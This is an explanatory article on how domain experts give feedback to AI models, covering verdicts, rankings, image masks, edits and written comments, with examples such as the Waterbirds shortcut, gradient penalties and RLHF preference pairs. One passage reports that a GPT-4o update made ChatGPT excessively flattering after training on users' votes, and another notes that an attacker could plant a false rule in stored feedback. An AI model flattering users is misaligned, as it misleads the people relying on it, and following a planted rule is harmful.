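# Interfaces for Expert Feedback on AI Models: Written Comments, Annotation and Direct Correction

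## In what ways can an expert tell a model that it is wrong?

Expert feedback is information that a person with domain knowledge gives about an AI model's output or reasoning to help correct or judge the model. For example, a radiologist might outline a tumour that a model missed, or a lawyer might rewrite a clause that a model drafted. Both use a feedback interface, which is the combination of screen, tool and question that determines what feedback they can give. In *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment*, Shi (2026) argues that researchers have focused mostly on training algorithms and often treat the interface as an implementation detail, although its design affects both how good the feedback is and how efficiently it can be collected.

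A classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, may correctly label a photograph of a gull on a lake "waterbird", but only because of the lake. It would give a sparrow in front of the same lake the same label. The lake is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but isn't the right reason for it.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built an image collection called Waterbirds to study this fault. They combined photographs of birds with photographs of water and land, so that waterbirds mostly appeared in front of water and landbirds mostly in front of land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. After standard training, their network classified 97.3% of test images correctly on average, but only 60.0% in the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.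 This lowest subgroup figure is called worst-group accuracy. The average can hide an even wider gap. When the researchers stopped standard training early, average accuracy was 93.8% and worst-group accuracy was 6.7%.

### Six responses to one photograph

Suppose an ornithologist looks at the gull and knows, perhaps from a highlighted map of the image, that the classifier relied on the lake.

The expert could answer yes or no. If the question is whether the label is correct, the truthful answer is yes, which does nothing to weaken the model's shortcut.

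An expert could rank two outputs. If the outputs are only the labels "waterbird" and "landbird", the ranking gives no more information than a yes to the correct label. If each output also includes a sentence of justification, one about the bird's bill and one about the lake, she can rank the one about the bill first, which gives some information about the reason.

The expert could draw a box around the lake, an annotation that shows where the problem is. The interface must specify what experts should mark, because the same box would give opposite instructions under the prompts "mark what matters" and "mark what to ignore."

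An expert could edit the model's output, which is direct revision. A one-word label that is already correct leaves her nothing to edit, but a caption such as "a waterbird, to judge by the lake" also includes a reason, which she can correct.

The expert could write "ignore the background". This comment identifies the fault and applies to every photograph, but it is imprecise because it doesn't specify whether the nest a bird is sitting on counts as background. She probably did not mean to include the nest.

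Or she could leave the output alone and change the training data, adding waterbirds on land until water no longer predicts the answer.

Expert feedback can address the model's answer or the reason for it, and can apply to one case or a whole class of cases. It also varies in how explicit it is. An expert can say that the model is wrong, show where the error is, correct it or explain it.

| Response | What it is about | Reach | Form |
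|---|---|---|---|
| Answer yes or no to the label | The answer | One photograph | Verdict |
| Rank two outputs | The answer, or the reason if the outputs contain one | One photograph | Verdict |
| Box the lake | The reason | One photograph | Location |
| Edit the output | The answer, or the reason if the output contains one | One photograph | Correction |
| Write "ignore the background" | The reason | Every photograph | Explanation |
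| Add waterbirds on land to the training data | The reason, indirectly | A class of photographs | Correction |

In the gull example, the model's output is right but its reason is wrong, so the expert needs a way to correct the reason. *Talking Back* (Dix, Turchi and colleagues, 2025) lists the ways in which people give input to AI systems. It counts accepting a model's output but rejecting the explanation that comes with it among the less common ones.

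It is easy to misjudge how widely an expert's reason applies, because people usually give reasons for single cases. Dix and colleagues use the example of hiring. A recruiter might say she chose one candidate for a doctorate and many publications, and another for industrial experience and large grants. Neither reason is a general rule, and the two would contradict each other if software treated them as rules. Dix and colleagues propose letting the person indicate how widely a reason applies. In Query-by-Browsing, a database tool that infers a query from the rows a user marks as wanted or unwanted, the user could also select a column. Selecting it for the whole table would mean "I judge by this column", and selecting it in one row would mean "I chose this row because of this value".

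*Comparison of Text-Based Inputs for Human-in-the-Loop Feedback in Vision–Language Models* (Shahriari, Hashky and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on feedback methods that differ in explicitness. Participants, who had a median age of 20 and received extra credit, checked written descriptions of short video clips. One group answered yes or no, another selected the wrong words, another replaced the wrong words, and another could rewrite the description freely. The researchers order these methods from least to most effort and information. But all of them address only what the description claims about the video, so an expert using any of them would have no way to object to a correct description that the model reached for a bad reason.

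### Words attached to marks

An interface can combine natural language, such as written comments, with annotation, such as structured labels, rankings or marks, though people often present the two as alternatives. In the video study, participants who replaced wrong words first selected a word, which is a mark, and then typed another, which is language.

*Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) combines written comments with annotation. In a pilot, three annotators highlighted passages they liked or disliked in a language model's responses and explained each choice in a phrase or a sentence. The researchers sorted these explanations into 20 reasons for liking a passage and 19 for disliking one, which became checkboxes. Four new annotators then highlighted passages, ticked boxes and added free text if they wished. Because the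 checkboxes are based on comments from the pilot, an objection that nobody raised there is lost unless an annotator writes it in the text field.

### Where the feedback goes

An expert may give feedback to steer a model, which means changing what it does, or to evaluate how good it is. If an ornithologist checks a hundred of a classifier's correct labels and counts how many depend on water, she is evaluating the classifier, and her count is useful to a buyer or an engineer even if nobody retrains it.

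The same click can be used both to measure whether users liked an answer and to train the model, and this can go badly. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, a study with the online marketplace eBay, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) examined the feedback forms of 32 generative AI products and sorted their designs along 16 dimensions, such as where the user finds the form and what format the feedback takes. They recall that in 2025 OpenAI reported that an update to its GPT-4o model had made ChatGPT excessively flattering. The causes OpenAI named included an additional training signal based partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. Such votes are a reasonable measure of whether someone liked an answer, but training on them rewards whatever people like. Frik and colleagues also note that a binary vote gives little indication of which aspect of the output the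 voter was judging.

Feedback meant to steer a model can enter its instructions (the text that accompanies a request), its training data or its parameters. A vision-language model takes text together with images or video, so an expert can give it the instruction "ignore the background", though the model may not follow it. The network in the Waterbirds experiment takes only an image, so someone has to convert that sentence into another form before it can affect the network.

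People can correct a model by relabelling its training data (the examples it learns from), adding to them or giving some of them more weight. Sagawa and colleagues repaired their own classifier this way. They supplied the group of each training image (for example, waterbird on land) and had the training procedure minimise the error on the worst group instead of the average error. They also used a strong penalty that kept the network from fitting its training images perfectly. Worst-group accuracy rose to 84.6%, and average accuracy was 96.6%. The penalty without the groups gave a worst-group accuracy of only 21.3%, so the improvement came from the knowledge about backgrounds. The researchers knew the backgrounds because they had made the images, but for ordinary photographs someone would have to look at each background and label it. Such repairs also do not always last. *Mitigating Spurious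 Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports that most existing methods lose worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds when the mix of species in the minority group changes.

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training uses data to change them. An engineer can also intervene directly inside the model, for instance by weakening the part of a network that responds to water.

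### From a judgement to a training signal

Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a smaller, chosen set of data. In its simplest form, the model learns to imitate good outputs, which can include text an expert has edited. A verdict contains no output to imitate, so it has to be used in a different way.

That route usually begins with a preference pair, which is two outputs for the same request with one recorded as better. Ranking K outputs gives K(K − 1)/2 such pairs, so ranking four outputs gives six pairs and ranking nine gives 36. According to Shi, OpenAI sped up data collection for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, by having annotators rank four to nine responses at a time.

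A reward model then learns from the pairs to give every output a score, r. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual assumption about fallible judges, the Bradley–Terry model, under which the chance that a person prefers output a to output b depends on the difference between their scores:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b)))

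When two options have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen, and a lead of 2 gives the higher-scoring option a chance of about 88%. Training the reward model adjusts its scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices, and the scores then guide the main model's training. A newer method, direct preference optimisation, skips the reward model and trains the main model directly on the pairs.

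A preference pair records which output the expert preferred, but not why. Kaufmann and colleagues cite research showing that reward models trained on comparisons are prone to attributing a preference to the wrong feature, because each comparison contains so little information. If the ornithologist tries to remove a shortcut by preferring the answer about the bill, and that answer is also longer, the reward model may learn another shortcut, which is to favour length.

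Richer feedback avoids some of this, but software has to translate it first. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) formally describes this translation. The interface records a raw measurement, such as a click, a slider position or a sentence. A translation procedure then converts the measurement into a target, which is the piece of behaviour the feedback concerns, and a value for that target. A button press needs hardly any translation. For language, the paper's simple example is a program that detects sentiment and returns −1, 0 or +1. Such a program would reduce "ignore the background" to a mild complaint at best, losing the reference to the background.

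### Published taxonomies

Metz and colleagues surveyed 141 papers and classified human feedback along nine dimensions. In their terms, "ignore the background" has a descriptive intent (other feedback evaluates, instructs, or has no intent). It concerns a feature rather than a particular instance, involves no comparison, applies to the model's entire behaviour, and covers hypothetical photographs as well as those the expert has seen. The other four dimensions are whether she expresses herself explicitly, whether she volunteers the feedback or answers a query, how many options she chooses among, and whether the model also learns from other sources.

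Whether an expert can volunteer feedback matters because many systems save human effort by asking only about the cases where the model is most uncertain. Such a system would rarely ask about a confident, correct answer that the model based on a lake, so an expert who can only respond to queries might never get the chance to mention the lake.

Kaufmann and colleagues build on an earlier version of this framework and reduce it to six attributes. They also sort types of feedback by whether a reward model can learn from them alone. It can learn from critiques, comparisons, improvements to an output and natural language, but not from labels that show which parts of an image are important, because a part is important only in relation to a task. For example, nobody can infer the right answer from the box around the lake without a label for the bird.

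The taxonomies do not always agree. Kaufmann and colleagues class natural language as explicit feedback because the person gives it deliberately. Metz and colleagues class it as implicit because a program must interpret it before a reward model can use it. Both classifications are sensible. The first is based on how the expert gives the feedback and the second on how the model uses it, and a comment that is clear to its author may still be hard to use as training data.

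### What counts as quality, and what counts as cost

Researchers who call one kind of feedback better than another may mean that it is more correct, that judges agree on it more, or that a model trained on it improves more.

Judging whether feedback is correct requires a standard set in advance. Shahriari and colleagues divided each video description into components, such as the subject, action, object and place. Participants earned a point for each component they rightly kept, corrected or removed, and their score was their total points divided by the number of components. A yes-or-no answer could score only 0 or 1, while participants who typed in extra true details could score above 1. The researchers acknowledge that the score reflects the amount of usable feedback as well as its correctness, so free text starts with an advantage.

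The agreement rate is how often a second judge, working independently, makes the same choice as the first. Researchers often report it as kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and 1 means perfect agreement. To measure improvement, researchers retrain a model on the feedback and test it. The result depends on which test they use, since retraining may raise accuracy on the group where the model does worst but leave average accuracy unchanged.

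These measures can diverge widely, as in the gull example. A hundred ornithologists would all correctly say that the gull is a waterbird, but their answers would not help correct the classifier's shortcut. If the same experts were asked to box whatever the classifier should ignore, some would box the lake and others the far shore or the sky, so their agreement would be poor even if every box helped.

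CH-Wang and colleagues found much the same thing with text. When all four annotators judged the same 100 items, they agreed moderately on which of two responses was better (a kappa of 0.47) but hardly at all on which passages to highlight. The researchers argue that a missing highlight doesn't imply disagreement, because annotators weren't asked to mark every flaw. They had the language model rewrite the disliked passages one by one, and used each version and the next as a preference pair. In head-to-head comparisons by human judges, the model trained on these pairs had an Elo rating (the system used in chess) of 1634, despite the low agreement on highlights, against 1465 for a model trained on choices between two responses. The margin is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 4 to 247 points, and the experiment used one small model.

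Metz and colleagues argue that comparisons of outputs a person has seen are likely to be the most consistent feedback, because the person has few ways to vary their response. This also limits how much information the person can give.

Effort can also be measured in several ways. The simplest is seconds per item. CH-Wang and colleagues recorded 455 seconds for a pair of responses with highlights and reasons, and 419 seconds for a choice alone. The difference was only 9%, probably because reading two long responses took most of the time in both cases. A second measure is the total expert hours for a project, including instructions, practice and work that is later discarded. Shahriari and colleagues excluded 13 of their 149 participants, mainly to keep the average quality of responses above a minimum. A third is the work of converting and checking the feedback, which may fall on someone other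 than the expert. A language model can cheaply expand a terse correction into a full explanation, but Shahriari and colleagues warn that it may add errors, which a person then has to catch.

Feedback that takes the expert less time can also take more work to apply. The ornithologist can draw a box around the lake in a few seconds, but she must draw another for the next photograph. She only has to write "Ignore the background" once, which also takes a few seconds, but then somebody has to work out what counts as background in several thousand images and test whether the classifier has stopped relying on it.

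## How does a label or a mark on an image change a model?

Training adjusts a classifier's parameters to reduce its loss, a number that measures how far its outputs are from the correct ones. For labels, the loss on one image is usually −log p (the natural logarithm), where p is the probability the model gives to the correct label. If the classifier gives the gull on the lake a probability of 0.10 of being a waterbird, the loss is 2.30, and training will change the parameters noticeably. If it gives 0.98, the loss is only 0.02, so an ornithologist who confirms the label changes almost nothing in the model. The loss depends only on p, so it is the same whether the model reached 0.98 by using the gull's bill or the lake behind it.

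More labels don't help a model learn the right reason if a shortcut always leads to the same answer. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) built a collection of tiny coloured images in two classes. In one class, the four corner pixels had the same colour and the three pixels in the middle of the top row all had different colours. In the other class, neither was true, so a network could classify every image correctly with either rule. Their network learned the corner rule every time they trained it from a new random start, and no label in the collection could have made it use the other rule instead.

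The same thing can happen with medical records. Ross and colleagues recall a model for predicting which pneumonia patients would return to hospital. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the model learned that it lowered the risk because patients with asthma had received better care. The recorded outcomes were accurate, so a doctor who checked them one by one would have found nothing to correct.

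### Marking what the model should ignore

To correct a model's reason, an expert needs some way to see it. For images this is usually a heatmap, which colours each pixel by its estimated influence on the output. Ross and colleagues calculate that influence with the input gradient, which is how steeply the output changes when a pixel changes slightly. The expert marks the pixels that should not matter, and software stores the marks as a mask, a grid with a 1 at each irrelevant pixel and a 0 everywhere else. Training then minimises this loss:

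L = −Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σⱼ (Aₙⱼ · ∂/∂xₙⱼ Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| n, k, j, i | Counters for the images, classes, pixels and parameters |
| yₙₖ | 1 if class k is the correct label for image n, otherwise 0 |
| ŷₙₖ | The probability the model gives to class k for image n |
| xₙⱼ | The value of pixel j in image n |
| Aₙⱼ | 1 if the expert marked pixel j in image n as irrelevant, otherwise 0 |
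| ∂/∂xₙⱼ | The slope of what follows with respect to that pixel |
| θᵢ | One of the model's parameters |
| λ₁, λ₂ | Settings for the strength of the two penalties |

The part before λ₁ is the ordinary label loss. The part with λ₁ penalizes the model when its log-probabilities are sensitive to a pixel the expert marked. The part with λ₂ is a common penalty on large parameters. For an image without a mask, A is all zeros, so the λ₁ part is zero and the image affects the loss only through its label.

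The penalty discourages the model from relying on a wrong reason but doesn't supply the right one. Ross and colleagues considered rewarding large gradients at relevant pixels, but decided against it because even a relevant pixel should often have a small gradient when the model is confident, and nobody knows in advance how large the gradient should be. They also preferred a penalty to deleting the marked pixels, since a person's mask may be imprecise.

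### A worked example with two features

Suppose a classifier receives only two numbers for each photograph. The first, x₁, is +1 for a waterbird's bill and −1 for a landbird's. The second, x₂, is +1 for water and −1 for land. The classifier calculates z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and gives "waterbird" the probability p = 1/(1 + e^−z) and "landbird" the probability 1 − p.

One version of this classifier has the weights (1, 3) and relies mostly on the water. Another has the weights (4, 0) and uses only the bill. For the gull on the lake, both features are +1, so both versions calculate z = 4 and p = 0.982 and have the same label loss.

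The expert now marks the water as irrelevant, so A = (0, 1). With two classes, the slope inside the penalty is w₂(1 − 2p). For the version that relies on water, this is 3 × (1 − 1.964) = −2.89, which squares to 8.36. With λ₁ = 0.01, the mark adds 0.084 to the loss.

| | Relies on water | Relies on the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (bill, water) | 1, 3 | 4, 0 |
| Probability of "waterbird", gull on water | 0.982 | 0.982 |
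| Label loss | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| Penalty for the marked water | 0.084 | 0 |
| Penalty for large weights (λ₂ = 0.0001) | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Total loss | 0.103 | 0.020 |
| Probability of "waterbird", gull on land | 0.119 | 0.982 |

The version that relies on water would have a slightly lower total loss than the other version without the mask (0.0191 against 0.0197), because its weights are smaller overall. Adding the mask makes its loss five times that of the other version.

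In practice, training moves the weights gradually. At the starting weights (1, 3), the label loss pushes both weights up slightly, while the penalty pushes the water weight down more than three times as hard. The water weight falls and the bill weight rises, which keeps the answer correct.

Ross and colleagues tested the penalty on handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. The shade of the square indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. A network that scored 96% on the original test images scored 55% on the altered ones. Training with masks over the squares restored accuracy to the original level. No expert took part, because the researchers had placed the squares themselves and could generate perfect masks.

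λ₁ is hard to choose because engineers usually try several values and keep the one with the highest accuracy on held-out images. If those images contain the same shortcut as the training images, this favours a model that uses the shortcut. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the label loss and the penalty are about the same size. In their tests, being off by a factor of ten made little difference.

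The same paper also describes a way to use an expert's judgement without asking for marks. Software trains a model, masks whatever that model relied on most, and trains another that has to rely on different evidence. After a few rounds, the expert can inspect several accurate models and choose the one that relies on the most sensible evidence. On the altered digits, a single extra round recovered the lost accuracy. The method only helps if one of the models happens to rely on good evidence.

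### Turning a mark into new training images

*Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (Teso and Kersting, 2018) presents CAIPI, a method that uses the expert's marks to create new training data. The model selects an unlabelled example, usually one it is uncertain about, and shows its predicted label with an explanation. A program called LIME produces the explanation by varying parts of the input, recording how the output changes, and fitting a simple weighted sum to the results.

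If the label is wrong, the expert corrects it. If the label and the explanation are both right, the expert does nothing. If the label is right but the explanation is wrong, the expert marks the parts that should not have counted. For each marked part, the software makes several copies of the example, changes only that part, and keeps the original label on every copy. Three marked parts with five copies each produce 15 new examples.

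For the gull, the copies might show the same bird against sand, grass or random noise, all labelled "waterbird". The software can also fill the marked part with the corresponding part of another training image from the same class, but that would be a poor choice here because most other waterbirds also have water behind them.

An uncorrected network scored 48% on small pictures of clothing with misleading corner squares. Adding one altered copy per training image raised this to 82%, and adding three or five raised it to 85%, about the same as with the gradient penalty. Teso and Kersting again simulated the corrections and assumed they were complete and correct.

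CAIPI works with any model, including those without usable gradients, because it changes only the training data. But someone has to decide what should replace a marked region, and Ross and colleagues prefer their penalty partly for this reason. The model must also be able to represent the correction. When Teso and Kersting tried CAIPI on the tiny coloured images, a linear classifier that could spread its weight over many features changed little. A similar classifier that favoured a few features moved clearly towards whichever rule the corrections supported.

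They also asked 17 undergraduates on a deep-learning course to watch a simulated system learn. The students saw the same predictions in every session, but different explanations. Without explanations, 35% believed the system had learned the correct rule. The share rose to 65% when the explanations converged on the right pixels, and fell to 12% when they did not. The students didn't correct anything, so the result is evidence of how well they could notice a bad reason in a toy problem, but little evidence of how well they could fix one.

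### Diseased leaves and the gel beneath them

Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, applied expert corrections to a real scientific problem. They photographed healthy and fungus-infected discs of sugar beet leaf and trained networks to tell them apart. A network trained on ordinary colour images reached 89% accuracy, averaged over the two classes. Another, trained on hyperspectral images, which record many more wavelengths, reached 99%.

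The 99% looked suspicious because only about half of the infected samples had visible spots. The researchers used Grad-CAM, a heatmap method that combines the features in a late layer of the network, weighted by their influence on a class. The heatmaps showed that the network was using the agar, the gel under the leaf discs. The researchers then trained the networks with feedback that marked this background as irrelevant, and applied the gradient penalty to the late layer instead of the pixels.

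After correction, accuracy on the ordinary test images fell from 99% to 95% for the hyperspectral network and from 89% to 87% for the colour network. The colour network still used the background in some cases. The researchers also tested the hyperspectral network on images after replacing the background with a uniform average. When the average came from whole images, the uncorrected network scored 50%, no better than guessing, and the corrected one scored 82%. When the average came only from the areas around the leaves, the scores were 81% and 87%.

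The uncorrected network did better on ordinary test images, and the benefit of the correction showed only when the researchers removed the shortcut from the test.

Schramowski and colleagues acknowledge that even an expert can't be certain what a valid explanation should look like for a leaf in an early stage of disease. She can still say that the gel is irrelevant, but she may not be able to outline the part of the leaf that matters.

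### Should the expert mark the right region or the wrong one?

*A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) compares six ways of using marks. Four penalise attention to irrelevant regions, one rewards attention to relevant regions, and one uses CAIPI's altered copies. The paper tests all six on images of digits and clothing with misleading corner squares, and on photographs of skin lesions, some with coloured patches beside the lesion. The table gives test accuracy for three of the methods.

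| Training | Digits | Clothing | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 78.9% | 58.3% | 88.4% |
| Penalty on irrelevant pixels (Ross and colleagues) | 98.8% | 89.4% | 88.1% |
| Altered copies (Teso and Kersting) | 98.9% | 87.7% | 87.5% |
| Reward for relevant regions | 96.6% | 58.2% | 87.7% |

Rewarding the relevant region worked on the digits but didn't help on the clothing, because a model can use the garment and still rely on the square in the corner. Penalising the square stops the model from relying on it, but may leave other shortcuts available. When Friedrich and colleagues penalised the coloured patches in the skin photographs, the heatmaps moved to the dark corners of some images, another shortcut they hadn't known about. When they rewarded the lesion instead, the heatmaps highlighted it more reliably. They recommend combining the two kinds of mark.

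No method improved accuracy on the skin lesions, although one reduced the heatmap's activation on the patches from 35% to about 1%. Friedrich and colleagues take the cleaner heatmaps as a sign that the correction worked. But since accuracy did not improve, the model's decisions may not have improved as much as its heatmaps did.

They also tested bad masks. On the clothing images, the gradient penalty raised accuracy by 31 points with correct masks and by 24 with incomplete ones. CAIPI, which trains the model on altered copies of the images, raised it by 29 points with correct masks but only 3 with incomplete ones, because part of the misleading square remained in every copy. So if an expert marks quickly and misses part of the problem, the accuracy gain shrinks much more with CAIPI than with the penalty.

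One of the other penalty methods gained 18.2 points on the digits with correct masks and 17.8 points with arbitrary ones, so the content of the feedback hardly mattered in that case. Detecting this requires training with arbitrary marks, as well as with an expert's marks and with no marks.

### Twelve engineers and a green star

Software produced the masks in all of these comparisons. Sun, Gao and colleagues (2023) asked people to make them in *Designing a Direct Feedback Loop between Humans and Convolutional Neural Networks*. The researchers built DeepFuse, an interface for finding and correcting unreasonable heatmaps, and tested it with 12 developers of image classifiers, most of them experienced. The images showed everyday scenes that required no medical or scientific knowledge.

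Participants had to repair a classifier that labelled photographs of people as male or female. The researchers had added a green star to a third of the male training images. In the validation images, which the participants inspected, and in the test images, the star appeared on every image of a woman and none of a man. The original classifier scored 47.6% on the test images.

DeepFuse groups the images by the objects under the hottest part of each heatmap. A participant decides which objects are relevant, and the program suggests which heatmaps are reasonable. She can change that judgement for one image or a whole group with a click. For each unreasonable heatmap, the program proposes an outline of the relevant object, which she accepts or redraws. Further training reduces label errors and the mismatch between the heatmap and the outline. This training took at least several hours, so participants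 returned the next day to see the result.

They spent an average of 25 minutes inspecting and marking (range 12 to 47). The 12 corrected models averaged 83.0% accuracy, up from 47.6%. Further training without any marks reached 79.0%, so most of the improvement did not depend on the marks, which added about four percentage points. Sun and colleagues report a highly significant difference, but they appear to have compared the 12 corrected models with a single model trained without marks.

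The test also can't fully distinguish a model that doesn't use the star from one that has learned to associate it with the female label, since either would do well on these images. The heatmaps make the second less likely. Their overlap with the person, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.12 in the original model, 0.26 after training without marks and 0.39 after training with marks. There was no comparison with meaningless marks.

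All 12 participants liked the idea of correcting a model this way, but six said that choosing the right region was subjective and that users would need consistent guidelines. Sun and colleagues expect this to matter more in specialist work, such as diagnosing tuberculosis from chest X-rays. Five participants doubted the approach would work for much larger collections. Others wanted to give some parts of a region more weight than others, which a mask of ones and zeros can't do.

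### Radiologists' boxes and newer models

The experiments up to 2022 mostly used small images and older kinds of network, so their accuracy figures are now mainly of historical interest. Faruqui and Dubey (2026), in *Learning from the Right Regions*, tried a related method on 15,000 chest X-rays on which radiologists had drawn boxes around 14 kinds of abnormality. Three of the four models they trained were transformers, networks that divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate to each other.

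A chest X-ray can show several abnormalities at once. A model might find an enlarged heart by looking at a scar on the lung, and a single mask that covered both would treat this as correct. Faruqui and Dubey therefore produce a separate Grad-CAM heatmap for each abnormality and compare it only with the boxes for that abnormality. Their loss is

L = label loss + α × explanation loss

where α sets the strength of the guidance. To calculate the explanation loss, they keep only the heatmap values that are at least half of the maximum, and take the share that falls outside the box. If the remaining values add up to 10, of which 4 are inside, the loss is 0.6. The model doesn't have to fill the box, because a rectangle around a lesion also contains healthy tissue. In this design the radiologist marks the relevant region, but the training penalises everything else.

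Without guidance, between 5% and 14% of the heatmap was inside the correct boxes, depending on the model. With full-strength guidance, this rose to between 40% and 63%, and guidance at a tenth of that strength produced most of the improvement.

Diagnosis changed much less. Faruqui and Dubey measured it with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses abnormalities or reports ones that aren't there. The score rose by 0.002, 0.016 and 0.037 in three models and fell by 0.014 in the fourth. They trained each version only once, so differences of this size could be due to chance. The test images came from the same collection as the training images, so a model could rely on peculiarities of that collection without lowering its score. The experiment therefore can't show whether the guided models would do better at another hospital.

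Newer architectures still need this kind of correction. *Beyond Classification* (2026) describes how a vision transformer may condense its image patches into an overall representation that supports the right diagnosis but is only weakly connected to the lesion.

### When the heatmap is wrong

All of this assumes that a heatmap shows what the model uses. Friedrich and colleagues also assume this, but call it an open question. They examined their corrected models with three kinds of heatmap and sometimes found opposite explanations for the same prediction. Training a digit network with the input-gradient penalty reduced activation on the misleading square from 23% to 0% according to input gradients, from 39% to 13% according to Grad-CAM and from 60% to 32% according to LIME. The correction therefore also appeared in the two kinds of heatmap not used in training, but the kind used in training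 gave the most favorable result.

A heatmap can also fail to show a fault, so an expert who sees only the heatmap has no reason to object. In one of their examples, Grad-CAM showed no activation on the square for an uncorrected network, although the network's test accuracy showed clearly that it was using the square.

Input gradients also have a weakness, because they measure the effect of a tiny change and the expert wants to know the effect of a large one. In the two-feature example, the slope of p with respect to water is only 0.053 for the gull on the lake, because p is already close to its maximum. Yet replacing the water with land reduces p from 0.982 to 0.119. This is partly why Ross and colleagues penalise the slopes of log-probabilities, which stay more consistent away from the boundary between classes.

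*Fine-tuning of explainable CNNs for skin lesion classification based on dermatologists' feedback* (2023) cites a similar warning from Teso that his own approach relies on a separate explanation program, which can be fragile and unfaithful to the model. Faruqui and Dubey used Grad-CAM both to train their X-ray models and to measure the improvement. They also caution that better agreement with the boxes doesn't establish that the models base their decisions on the boxed regions.

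A more convincing check is to alter the marked region and see whether the model's answer changes, as Schramowski and colleagues did with the gel. The heatmap can still help the expert decide where to look.

### Reasons that have no location

A mark can only show where something is in an image. Suppose a skin-lesion classifier relies on a slight colour cast from one clinic's camera. The cast covers the whole picture, so masking it would also hide the lesion. Or suppose the classifier relies on the lesion's colour when a dermatologist would rely on its texture. She would outline the same area to indicate either feature.

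Another difficulty is that a radiologist has nowhere to draw a box when she calls an X-ray normal because she looked for an abnormality and found none. In Faruqui and Dubey's method, the explanation loss applies only to abnormalities that are present and have a box. Of their 1,500 test images, 1,060 showed none of the 14 abnormalities. If the training images have a similar mix, the method gives the model no guidance about the reasoning behind most of their labels.

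With a concept bottleneck model, an expert can correct some reasons that have no location in the image. The model estimates a set of named concepts, such as "webbed feet" or "hooked bill", and then predicts the label from those estimates alone. Suppose grass hides a gull's feet, and the model gives "webbed feet" a value of 0.1 and predicts "landbird". The ornithologist can change the value to 1, and the model immediately recalculates the label. The model could also represent texture, or the absence of a finding, if somebody has made it one of the concepts.

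Changing a concept's value corrects one prediction but doesn't change the model's parameters. To correct future predictions, an engineer has to add the corrected value to the training data for the concept, or change how much the concept counts towards the label. Somebody also has to choose the concepts in advance and label enough images with them. The model can still use the shortcut when it estimates a concept. For example, it may have learned to estimate "webbed feet" from the lake.

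### One mask for each image

Since the expert has to mark the lake separately in each photograph, the model must learn during training what the marked regions have in common.

Correcting a model with masks may not take many examples if the shortcut always looks the same. On the digits and clothing with corner squares, Friedrich and colleagues found that the gradient penalty needed only a few dozen masks. Ross and colleagues at first needed about 1,000 masks, or 5% of their training images, to move the network from the corner rule to the other one. When every small batch of training images included some with masks, 50 masks were enough. These patterns were simple and regular, and the varied backgrounds behind real birds could well require more masks.

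Tables are easier, because a column has the same meaning in every row, so an expert could mark it as irrelevant in all of them with one click. Ross and colleagues combined measurements of flowers with measurements from breast cancer samples, so that either set could predict the label. Their network's accuracy fell from 92% to 81% when they removed the flower measurements from the test data. When they trained the network with the four flower columns marked as irrelevant, its accuracy was almost the same with and without them.

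DeepFuse brings some of this convenience to images by letting a user judge as a group all the heatmaps that fall on the same type of object. It relies on an object detector that recognises 80 everyday types of object, including neckties and bicycles, but none of the 14 abnormalities in the chest X-rays.

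## How does a written correction change a model?

Unlike a mask, the comment "ignore the background" applies to every photograph at once, but an engineer still has to convert it into a form that can change the model. The engineer can add it to the text the model receives with a request, use it to change the training data, or use it to obtain a better output or a score and then fine-tune the model on the result.

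These routes differ in how long the correction lasts. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods that steer language models with words and sorts them by when the words take effect. Suppose a tutor tells a model that a calculation should divide by 2, not by 4. The remark repairs one answer if it stays in the conversation, but if it is added to the training data, it can change later answers for everyone, including people whose calculation should divide by 4.

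### Comments in the instructions

A language model calculates the probability of each next word from all the text before it. Call the request x₀, the model's first answer y₀ and the expert's comment c₀. The interface joins them into a longer request,

x₁ = x₀ + y₀ + c₀

and the model generates a revised answer, y₁, from x₁. The parameters stay the same, so the comment has no effect once it drops out of the text. This makes a correction easy to try and easy to withdraw, but the expert may have to repeat it in every conversation.

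Software can save feedback and add it to later prompts. Tayal and colleagues describe systems that store it word for word, such as Reflexion, and systems that condense it into rules, such as ExpeL, which compares successful and failed attempts at a task. A stored rule that is wrong or outdated keeps influencing new answers until somebody removes it, and an attacker may be able to plant a false one.

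A written comment can go to a different model from the one that made the mistake. In *Improving Neural Model Performance through Natural Language Feedback on Their Explanations*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2021) introduced MERCURIE, a system in which a second model uses the comment to rewrite the first model's explanation. The task was to decide whether new information strengthens or weakens a hypothesis. For example, given that the ocean causes erosion, bigger waves strengthen the hypothesis that rocks become smaller. The first model's explanation was a graph of events that promote or hinder one another. Two human judges examined 100 of these graphs and found that 70% repeated at least one event.

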